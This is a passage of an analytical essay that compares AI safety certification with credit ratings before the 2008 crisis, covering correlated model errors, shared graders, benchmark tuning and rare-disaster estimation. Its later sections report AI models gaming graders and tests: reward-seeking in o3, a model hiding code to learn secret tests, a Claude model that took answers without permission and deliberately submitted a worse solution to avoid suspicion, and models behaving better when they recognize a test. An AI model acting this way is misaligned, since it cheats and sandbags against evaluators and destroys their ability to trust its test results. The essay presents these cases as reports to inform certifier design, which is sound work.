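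Diffusion of responsibility is a different problem from correlation. A correlated checker misses what the first agent missed, while an agent in a team may stop checking because it regards safety as someone else's job, which raises p itself in the formula. In the experiment, having copies review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, together with a written safety specification, worked best. All the models came from Anthropic and no team mixed models, so the experiment can't show whether a more varied team would have done better.

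### Different models, similar mistakes

An organization that worries about copies might buy from two companies instead of one. How much this helps depends on how often their models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this using the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

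When two models both answered a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies.

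This last result would be worrying if it continued, because the models people rely on most would be the ones most likely to fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern in 130 models using a stricter measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Their measure removes such chance agreement and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement:

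similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Question difficulty probably isn't the main reason models make the same mistakes, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. Difficulty can explain some of the overlap. Good models no longer miss the easy questions, so the ones they still miss have a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to right than others. Neither team could establish the cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists plausible causes: companies train on overlapping public data, build on the same base models and evaluate against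 the same tests. It also cites work by Ron and colleagues in which combining different models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when many organizations rely on similar models. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. But an applicant whom one model misjudged could not count on the next employer's model to judge them differently.

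Forecasting models are also closely correlated, at 0.77 according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). By the effective-number formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more such models could never raise that figure above 1.3.

The value of using different models depends on how their answers are combined. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models in which those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the models were safety checks and one objection was enough to stop an action, all 15 together would miss far less than the best one alone. They would also raise many false alarms, since even the weakest model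 could stop an action.

That design works only if at least one model detects the problem, so it matters how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers and found that all 67 failed together on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Chen compared this rate with the prediction of a Gaussian copula, the kind of statistical model used in the rating agencies' CDO software. The copula gives each AI model (or each bond) a hidden score, correlates the scores to a chosen degree, and counts a failure whenever a score falls below a cutoff.

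Even with a separate correlation for every pair of models, the copula predicted that all 67 would fail together only 2.3% of the time. Chen also tried a version that allows more simultaneous failures, but it predicted only 2.6%. On some problems, all the models apparently fail for a common reason that pairwise correlations don't capture. Chen compares this to CDOs, where traders also needed a higher correlation to explain the prices of the safest tranches than those of the other tranches.

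The result is based on 17 problems out of 330, so the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by all 67 models. Even so, a certifier should be wary of using pairwise correlations to calculate the risk that every model fails on the same problem, because accurate pairwise figures may still give an answer that is half the true risk.

### Shared graders and shared tests

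Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade the output of other models, because there is too much of it for people to read. If the grader and the model make the same mistakes, the grader will pass wrong answers. Using the Helm data, Kim and colleagues treated various models in turn as the judge, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. They found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

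Barring a model from grading itself doesn't remove its bias toward similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers, then compared the grades with those models' results on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy, and it extended to models from other companies.

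Adding more graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair. The nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right.

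A judge counts as wrong here if it disagreed with the most common human answer. People disagreed among themselves about many of these items, so the judges probably look worse than they would on clear-cut questions. Kohli still found almost the same result, about two effective votes, on a different task in which judges chose the better of two responses.

Gorbett and colleagues studied the simplest version of this arrangement, in which two models check the same statements. They used 15 models from five families and trained a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But pairing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families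 did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

By the formula for joint failure, correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. A more accurate second grader may well be a better choice than one that differs more from the first. Joint errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so an auditor would do better to measure the pair it intends to use than to assume that models from two different companies are independent.

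The same paper describes a way to detect some joint errors without knowing the right answers. The auditor gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models agreed on were false, and the method could prove that at least 11% were. The method can't detect an error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is how better models tend to fail. Finding no shared errors is therefore weak evidence that two graders are independent.

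Evaluators can also fail together by using the same test, though the evidence on this is thinner than on graders. METR and the UK AI Security Institute now share their testing software. This makes results easier to compare and means more people look for bugs, but a bug that nobody finds would affect both organizations' results. Shared habits carry the same risk. If every evaluator had used the institute's old token limit for hacking tests, they would all have underestimated the newer models, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the error.

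In the mortgage market, banks designed CDOs around the agencies' published rating models, and the CDOs were all much alike. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) point out in *Credit Rating Crisis* that any mistake in such a model was compounded across the many CDOs built with it.

### An outside shock and a built-in flaw

Mortgages in Ohio and Florida had different borrowers and different houses, but they defaulted together because house prices fell. Copies of an AI model share their flaws from the day the developer finishes training it. This gives an AI auditor an advantage, because a flaw found in one copy is present in all of them, so a million copies are no harder to test than one. A rating agency can learn very little about one borrower from another borrower's file.

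The second advantage is that a developer who runs the model on its own servers can correct the flaw or add a filter for every customer at once, whereas no single change could have fixed 5,000 mortgages.

The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because the mortgage securities also shared a dependence on rising house prices from the start. Cordell and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis in which the investment bank Lehman Brothers worked out how new subprime bonds would do at different rates of house price growth. It concluded that BBB bonds risked a downgrade if growth merely slowed to 5% a year. So at least one bank had found the flaw before prices fell, about two years ahead of the mass downgrades. The bank could have warned investors, but by then the loans already in the pools could not be fixed.

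Outside shocks can affect AI models too. A flaw may do no harm for months because nobody knows how to exploit it. If someone then publishes a method, attackers can use it against every copy on the same day. The developer can repair all the copies, but this helps most if it learns of the flaw before attackers do or can respond within hours.

Central repair is also risky, because a bad update reaches every copy and harms every customer at once. Developers can limit this risk by giving the update to a small share of users first, but this leaves the others exposed to the original flaw for longer.

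Mistakes shared by different companies' models are harder to deal with and more closely resemble the mortgage case. No single developer can fix them, because correcting its own model doesn't help customers of the others. A flaw in a widely used grader is worse in one respect, because it could undermine certificates for models that don't have the flaw.

Certifiers could at least make such problems traceable. Every subprime bond had an identification number, which let Cordell and colleagues trace it. An AI certificate could likewise list the exact model version, any base model it came from, the models that graded it and the software that ran the tests. If a grader turned out faulty, certifiers could quickly find every certificate that relied on it.

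## Optimizing against the test

Shared errors can arise by accident, but a bank that needs a AAA rating or a developer that needs a safety certificate also has good reason to look for weaknesses in the certifier's test and design its product to exploit them.

Optimization against the test means changing a product so that it scores better on the certifier's test without improving what the test is meant to measure. A driving school does this if it drills its pupils on the streets around the test center. More of them pass, but they drive no better anywhere else. Honest improvement raises the score too, so a certifier can't tell the two apart from the score alone. It needs a second measurement, on material that nobody could prepare for:

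inflation = gain on the known test − gain on unfamiliar material of the same kind

When an AI model gains 20 points on a public test, most of the improvement is real if it also gains 15 points on new questions of the same kind, but almost none is if it gains only 2.

A lenient certifier is a different problem, because the product stays the same and the standard falls, as when an agency gives a security a higher rating than its own model produces. The two problems can make each other worse. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that if an error in one agency's model inflates its ratings, issuers who know about the error will take their business to that agency.

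### How banks used the rating software

S&P gave its rating software, CDO Evaluator, free to the banks that arranged CDOs. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) explains how it worked, using data on 531 CDOs of corporate loans. The software simulated defaults in the pool. S&P then looked up the rate at which corporate bonds with the desired grade default, which was 0.14% over seven years for AAA bonds. To earn AAA, a tranche had to survive any level of defaults that the pool had more than a 0.14% chance of exceeding. In the typical deal, a AAA tranche had to survive defaults on 41% of the pool, compared with 26% for a BBB tranche.

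The software's "excess collateral" output gave the percentage of assets that a bank could remove, or had to add, for the deal to provide "just enough" support for a given rating. A bank could therefore try one design after another before S&P's rating committee saw any of them.

Banks sometimes gave tranches more protection against defaults than their ratings required. By the banks' own calculations, the median AAA tranche could survive defaults on 48.5% of the pool, about eight percentage points more than it needed to. For BBB tranches, the margin was only two points.

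Banks that knew the model also knew what it rewarded. Before December 2005, S&P assumed a correlation of 0.30 between companies in the same industry and zero between companies in different industries. The next version assumed 0.15 and 0.05. The effective-number formula shows what this was worth to a bank. With unequal correlations, the effective number for 100 equal loans is 100 divided by one plus the sum of a loan's correlations with the other 99:

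| Pool of 100 equal loans | Effective number, old assumptions | Effective number, new assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 industries, 10 loans each | 27 | 15 |
| 20 industries, 5 loans each | 45 | 16 |

Under S&P's old assumptions, a bank could make a pool look much safer by spreading it over more industries, even though a recession would hit all of them. The updated assumptions almost eliminated this effect. In their study of the rating crisis, Benmelech and Dlugosz report that S&P put 35 tranches from 18 existing deals on a watch list after the update.

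But the new version also had a loophole, which Mark Adelson, then head of structured finance research at Nomura Securities, pointed out in 2006. S&P's published tables gave a seven-year asset-backed security rated AA+ a 0.168% chance of default. A CDO tranche could have a 0.285% chance and still be AAA. By those tables, a bank could repackage a single AA+ security as a CDO and get a AAA rating. Adelson offered this as a thought experiment, not as something banks had done. His example appears in Barnett-Hart (2009), *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis that assembled data on 735 CDOs of asset-backed securities.

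### Different pools, similar ratings

The deals looked alike, as they would if banks were designing them to fit the rating software. Among the 531 corporate-loan CDOs, 63% used one of four combinations of grades. All but one had a AAA tranche. The median share of a deal in that tranche was 73%, and in half of the deals the share was between 68% and 75%. Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that the deals were similar because banks were seeking the highest rating at the lowest cost under a boilerplate rating model.

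However, they think investors mattered too. Buyers could compare deals more easily if all of them followed the same pattern, and many wanted AAA securities. The pools were also already alike, since 85% had an average rating of B, well below investment grade, so they should get similar ratings even if nobody was gaming the ratings.

Barnett-Hart's data are stronger evidence because the pools varied more. The data show a "striking uniformity" in the share of each deal rated AAA, despite wide differences in the assets and in the quality of the banks' work. The agencies' models used only five facts about each asset: its current rating, maturity, type, country and industry. A bank could fill a pool with the weakest BBB bonds it could find, and the models would treat them like any other BBB bonds of the same type and maturity.

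Some banks seem to have chosen assets much better than others. CDOs from Goldman Sachs were among the best performers and those from J.P. Morgan consistently did worse, and the bank's identity still helped to predict performance after Barnett-Hart accounted for the type of assets. So the ratings missed something that affected performance. The weaker banks may have been careless rather than exploiting the models. The average cushion below the AAA tranches also shrank, from 25% in 2002 to under 15% in 2007. This could be because banks became better at using the software or because the agencies became more generous, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

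### When lenders respond to the score

Mortgage lenders also responded to what the rating models measured. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) built a statistical model of default from subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and applied it to later loans. The model used the kind of facts that the agencies used, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. It predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% defaulted.

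Rajan and colleagues argue that a lender who keeps a loan has a reason to find out whether the borrower's job is at risk or the appraiser has overvalued the house. A lender who plans to sell the loan doesn't, because the buyer can't verify such things and won't pay for them. Borrowers who got loans with a credit score of 620 were therefore riskier in 2004 than in 1998, when lenders turned away more of the bad risks with that score. In the version published in 2015, they write that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even if the unreported ones were worse.

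The errors fit this explanation. They were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom the unreported facts mattered most. A model the researchers built from the earliest loans had an average error close to zero on loans from 1999 and 2000, before sales of loans took off. Falling house prices explain part of the later failure, but about half of the error remained after the researchers accounted for them and kept updating the model with newer loans.

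No lender had to cheat for this to happen. The scores could stay the same while everything they left out got worse.

### Picking the best of many AI models

A public AI benchmark gives developers much the same opportunity that free rating software gave banks. Developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, adjust the model and publish the best result. They could even train a model on the answers.

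Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, looks harder to exploit because its questions keep changing. Users type in whatever they want, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could tune to it anyway. The leaderboard let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies.)

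The researchers also tried the method themselves. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. On the leaderboard's scale, a lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of the votes.

Luck alone can produce much of such a lead. The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, or roughly two standard errors. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. If a company submitted 27 identical models, the highest score would therefore be about 21 points too high on average.

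Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would appear to be about 29 points better than the average variant, and slightly more than half of that lead would be luck. A certifier can remove the luck by testing the winner again and publishing only the new score. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score, including those of private variants, which would at least show readers how many tries a company had.

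Neither remedy helps if the developer has trained the model for the test. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training the same. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test closely related to the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Some of this gain is real progress, since the leaderboard's users presumably want good answers to their questions. But the score would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of general ability.

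Frequent testing also gives a company more material to train on. When the researchers went from testing one private model to testing three, they collected 19.4% of the leaderboard's prompts, up from 5.9%. New questions prevent memorization, but a developer can still learn what kind of question to expect and what kind of answer wins votes.

### Training a model to please its grader

A developer can also unintentionally produce a model that optimizes against tests. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for satisfying a grader, which may be a program that runs a few checks or another AI model. The model can sometimes satisfy the grader without doing what the developer wanted.

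In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI set out to measure reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Reward-seeking was hard to measure because a model that cares about its developer's wishes and one that cares only about its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

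To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. These are the shares of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise:

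| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise at a rate close to the 87% in the table. It behaved honestly mainly when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty.

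Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users and OpenAI's leadership. There was little change between versions when the documents left out the grader and described a conflict between other parties, such as users and the leadership. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party on short programming tasks.

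These results mostly cover programming, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. OpenAI's customers never used these versions of o3. But the experiment shows why a good score on a safety test can be weak evidence. If a trustworthy model and a model that optimizes only for its grader's approval both pass 99% of the time, a pass doesn't help the certifier tell them apart.

Training can strengthen a model's tendency to please graders even if nobody rewards that tendency directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of each action. A second trait, which did not affect the reward, became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and less common if it tended to accompany poor ones. If no action had the trait to begin with, training couldn't produce it.

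As a rough example, suppose that a model reasons about what the grader will reward in 10% of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50%. If each round of training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the share of attempts that involve this reasoning rises from 10% to about 12% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty.

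Varied training may make this problem worse, even though it stops a model from relying on the quirks of a single test. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, while a habit that suits one kind is rewarded only there. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at the start. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model.

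Training can also make a certifier's evidence unreliable. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because the model may openly discuss taking a shortcut. If training penalizes such remarks, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and an auditor can't tell from the reasoning which has happened. Certifiers should therefore ask developers which of the certifier's measurements, if any, they used in training.

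Some models exploit the evaluator's test themselves. Højmark and colleagues recount METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its intermediate submissions, hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Certifiers may therefore have to keep their questions secret from the model as well as from its developer.

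### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. Recognizing a test is different from trying to please a grader, although the two often go together. A model could recognize a test and still behave as usual, or it could try to please a grader when there isn't one.

OpenAI's alignment researchers acknowledge in a post that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioral tests. Højmark and colleagues recently found that when they told models in the prompt what the grader wanted, some treated the information as a trap. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted the code that users would prefer because it took the conflict between grader and users to be a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore used invented documents instead. In other tests designed to bring out grader-pleasing, the two versions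 of o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

The written reasoning doesn't reveal every case. The same paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In a separate incident, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

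A little arithmetic shows how much this could distort a certificate. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test:

misbehavior seen in tests = (1 − share of tests recognized) × misbehavior when unaware

If a certifier runs 300 tests and sees no misbehavior, it can normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the model recognizes half of them as tests, only the other 150 show how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the upper limit on that rate rises to 2%. The limit is 10% if the model recognizes 90% of the tests, and the tests provide no limit if it recognizes all of them.

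This is the worst case, because a model that recognizes a test doesn't always change its behavior. Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test, which would make them behave better in use. A certifier therefore needs to know how often a model identifies its task as a test, both during testing and in real use. The test result may be about right if the two rates are equal, but it may be misleading if the model can distinguish tests from real work.

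Capable models are likely to get better at telling tests from real work, and test designers make this easier. Tests of dishonesty tend to put a model in a contrived dilemma, with a tempting opportunity and all the relevant files close by, while most real work is messier.

### Keeping tests secret and changing them

In the mortgage market, only people adapted to the test, so a rating agency could have understood what was happening by watching lenders and banks. AI developers adapt in the same way when they tune their models to a benchmark, and the lesson of 2008 applies to them almost unchanged. If the developer knows the test and profits from a good score, the score will gradually mean less. The comparison fails when a model adapts its own behavior to the test, because a home loan doesn't respond to being rated.

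An AI certifier can publish its standard and keep the exact test tasks secret. A developer needs to know what its model must not do, but it doesn't need to know the tasks. The rating agencies mostly gave up this kind of secrecy. Banks needed to know how large a tranche could be and still get AAA, and S&P gave them the tool to work it out.

When an outside tester sends secret test questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. Singh and colleagues note that companies that ran their own models for Chatbot Arena could collect every prompt the models received. A test may therefore stay secret for only one use, unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions or runs the model where its staff can't see them. Writing good replacement questions is expensive, especially for tasks that would take a skilled person days.

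Secrecy also makes the certifier harder to check. Barnett-Hart reports that in 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission criticized the rating agencies for not disclosing significant parts of their rating process. Banks had enough access to the agencies' software to exploit it, but outsiders still couldn't tell how the agencies reached some of their decisions. An AI certifier should instead publish its methods and its reasons for each decision, and hide only the current tasks. It can let a regulator or a second certifier inspect those tasks, and publish them once they are out of use.

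Changing the test helps if the new version differs enough that tuning to the old one no longer works. Chatbot Arena's questions changed daily, but tuning still worked because the new questions resembled the old ones. In December 2005, S&P made a deeper change to how its model treated a whole class of risk, which immediately raised doubts about existing deals. But S&P kept the same arrangement with the banks, which could start designing deals for the new version as soon as they had it.

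A certifier can also use a secret test to find out whether the public one still works. If scores rise much faster on the public test than on the secret one, developers are probably tuning their systems to the public one. The rating agencies could have made a similar check by comparing predicted and actual defaults for each year's loans. Rajan and colleagues found that their model already underestimated defaults on loans made in 2001, when house prices were still rising. An agency that tracked those loans for two years could have had a warning by the end of 2003, well before the worst loans were made. The check is much faster for AI, because the certifier can run both tests in the same week.

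Secret tasks are less effective against a model that tries to please its grader, because it may be able to guess what any reasonable grader would reward without having seen the task. The experiment with two copies is more promising. It changes what the model believes about the grader and checks whether its behavior changes to match. A rating agency couldn't have given two groups of identical lenders opposite beliefs about its software. An AI certifier can do this with identical copies of a model, but only if the developer lets it train them, and few outside auditors have that access today. Even then, the documents may fail to change a model's beliefs in some settings, and differences in how they are written could bias the result.

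Monitoring in real use may also restrain such a model, since it would then be graded after training as well as during it. But monitoring wouldn't cover stolen copies or models with public weights, and a model with some other goal might satisfy its monitors only for as long as they could stop it.

Secrecy and novelty help least when a model can recognize tests, because an unfamiliar test can still look like a test. Tests for such a model need to be realistic. Certifiers could build them from records of real work, leaving in the unfinished files and irrelevant messages, and compare the model's behavior on them with its behavior in use. They could also ask developers for measurements of the model's internal activity, which don't depend on its written output.

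Training models not to mention that they suspect a test would be a mistake, though developers will be tempted to solve the problem this way. A model might keep acting on its suspicions without mentioning them, and the certifier would lose one of its few ways of noticing.

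## Catastrophes with no precedent in the data

A test that no bank or AI model could game would still leave a certifier with the problem of disasters that have never happened. People often put the housing crash in this group. *Financial Crisis Primer* (2010) describes a 30% national fall in house prices as beyond investors' "wildest fears". But a disaster can be missing from a certifier's calculations for three different reasons:

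- It is unrecorded. It has never happened, or nobody kept a record of it, so the certifier needs some other kind of evidence.
- It is omitted. It happened, but the certifier's data leave it out, often because they start too late. Longer or broader data would help.
- It is underweighted. Somebody has described it and worked out what it would do, but has given it too low a probability. More data may not help, because the mistake is one of judgment.

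The housing crash was mostly omitted and underweighted. Only its depth came close to being unrecorded.

### House prices in the rating models

In 2003 Moody's introduced M3, a model for securities backed by prime and Alt-A loans. It ran every loan in a pool through 1,250 economic scenarios, which varied interest rates, unemployment and house prices. House prices rose by an average of about 4% a year across the scenarios, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The Commission's final report found that the model put little weight on a sharp nationwide fall in prices, and that Moody's never changed this even as prices reached unprecedented levels. Moody's did not start using a similar model for subprime loans until late 2006, when prices were already falling.

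Even 1,250 scenarios are too few to identify a AAA security by counting its losses, because the grade depended on events too rare to show up reliably in that many scenarios. Moody's benchmark for AAA was an expected loss of less than 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. A tranche that lost 2% of its principal in one scenario and nothing in the other 1,249 would be at that limit, since 2% divided by 1,250 is 0.0016%.

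The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein* shows that Moody's filled this gap with judgment. Stein led the group that built the subprime model. The historical data produced losses that Moody's mortgage analysts thought too low, so the group adjusted the model until its results matched the analysts' views. To set the cushion for a AAA tranche, the model took the worst of the 1,250 scenarios and more than doubled its loss. The analysts' expectations also determined that multiplier, because the historical data "provided no guidance".

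This was more cautious than relying on the data alone. Stein also said that adding data from the crisis still did not produce large enough losses in the worst cases. But the analysts' judgment was now the only safeguard, and Jay Siegel, a former Moody's manager who helped develop the earlier model, said their company did not believe in a national housing bubble.

Fitch relied more openly on recent history. Coval and colleagues quote Robert Rodriguez, chief executive of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, on what Fitch staff told his firm in March 2007. The staff said Fitch's model assumed that house prices would grow modestly, as they had over the previous 50 years. The model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time. If prices fell by 1% or 2% for a long time, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. Those 50 years began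 in 1957, long after the Great Depression, so this is a clear case of an omitted event.

To rate CDOs, Moody's also had to estimate the correlations between mortgage securities, or how likely they were to default together, and it had hardly any defaults to learn from. According to *The CDO Machine*, Gary Witt, a former manager in the CDO unit, said of the correlations that Moody's asked its analysts how closely related the securities seemed and "made them up". Moody's later based its estimates on years when house prices were rising and few borrowers fell behind, then adjusted them by hand. By these estimates, two mortgage securities were less correlated than two securities backed by credit card debt or car loans. In late 2008 Moody's switched to a correlation two to three times as high.

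The move from guesswork to data may not have been an improvement, because data from a boom don't include a crash, which an analyst who guesses can at least imagine. Witt had also proposed checking whether the correlations assumed for CDOs were consistent with those assumed for the mortgage securities inside them. His superiors approved, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed.

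### The forecast that had everything but the odds

Investment banks had already worked out what a crash would do. In August 2005 analysts at Lehman Brothers published predicted losses for a pool of new subprime loans under five assumptions about house prices, with a probability for each:

| Lehman's scenarios | House price growth per year | Probability | Predicted loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
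| The three most favorable | 5% or more | 80% | 1% to 6% |
| "Pessimistic" | 0% | 15% | 11.1% |
| "Meltdown" | −5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Prices then fell faster than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 forecasters expected loans made around the same time to lose around 22%. Lehman's analysts therefore understood the link between prices and losses quite well, but they misjudged the probabilities of the scenarios, shown in the third column.

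Predicting mortgage losses at a given level of house prices may have been easier than predicting the prices themselves. An economist writing for Econlib (2013) thought the reverse, and was bewildered that experts could get the losses right and the prices wrong. House prices grew at different rates in different cities, so analysts could compare how borrowers in each had fared, and JPMorgan's analysts made accurate predictions this way. Nobody could compare different national economies to find out how often prices fall across the whole country.

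Even by Lehman's optimistic odds, many CDOs did not qualify for a AAA rating. Lehman, which was enthusiastic about these securities, put the chance of the meltdown scenario at 5%. In that scenario, all but the highest-rated subprime tranches would suffer massive losses, so every tranche of a CDO made of BBB tranches would probably fail. By Fitch's figures, AAA bonds default only 0.19% of the time over ten years, and a 5% chance of default corresponds to a rating near the bottom of investment grade. An agency could therefore have seen from Lehman's forecast that the AAA rating was wrong, without predicting the crash.

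Moody's had similar warnings from its own staff. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a subsidiary separate from the ratings business, said national house prices would probably fall in 2007, for the first time since the Depression. It expected double-digit falls in nearly 20 metropolitan areas. In March 2007 the ratings business itself calculated what would happen to a CDO full of subprime securities if 10% of them defaulted at once and the rest lost four grades. It found that every tranche would be downgraded, and that all those below AAA would drop out of investment grade. Moody's stressed that this was not a forecast. Even after its first mass downgrade in July 2007, it rated another $51 billion of CDOs and gave 88% of that amount its top grade.

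### Were there useful precedents?

The Depression showed that house prices could fall nationwide, but it was a single event in a different mortgage market. Stein called the depth of the recent fall unprecedented since the banking rules changed, and data from the 1930s would have been little help in predicting how subprime borrowers behave. The Depression was still relevant to the simpler question of whether the scenarios should include a nationwide fall.

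Regional busts showed what borrowers do when their houses lose value, but not how often every region falls at once. Siegel told the commission that Moody's statistics might have covered some of the falls in individual states, but that the national fall was more severe than anything they implied. The national fall is what matters for a pool of loans from all over the country. The regional record could even mislead an agency, because each bust left most of the country unharmed and made geographic mixing look like good protection.

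How unprecedented the crash was also depends on when it is measured. National house prices had fallen about 4% from their peak when the mass downgrades began in July 2007. The fall reached 15% by early 2008 and 31% by early 2009, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The 4% fall was not extraordinary, unlike the eventual 31%. Fitch's model would have failed even with flat prices, and the weakest securities were in danger as soon as prices stopped rising.

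The boom was also unprecedented, but it was visible in data that everyone had. *All In*, another chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, notes that national house prices had never risen so far or so fast. After inflation, they grew 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000, then more than 7% a year until 2005. They would have had to fall by about a quarter to return to the earlier trend. The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages, reasoned this way and made $15 billion. A rating agency could have done the same analysis without any record of a crash.

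### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a disaster has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean trials, a certifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. (With fewer than about 30 trials, the exact formula gives a noticeably lower limit than the shortcut.)

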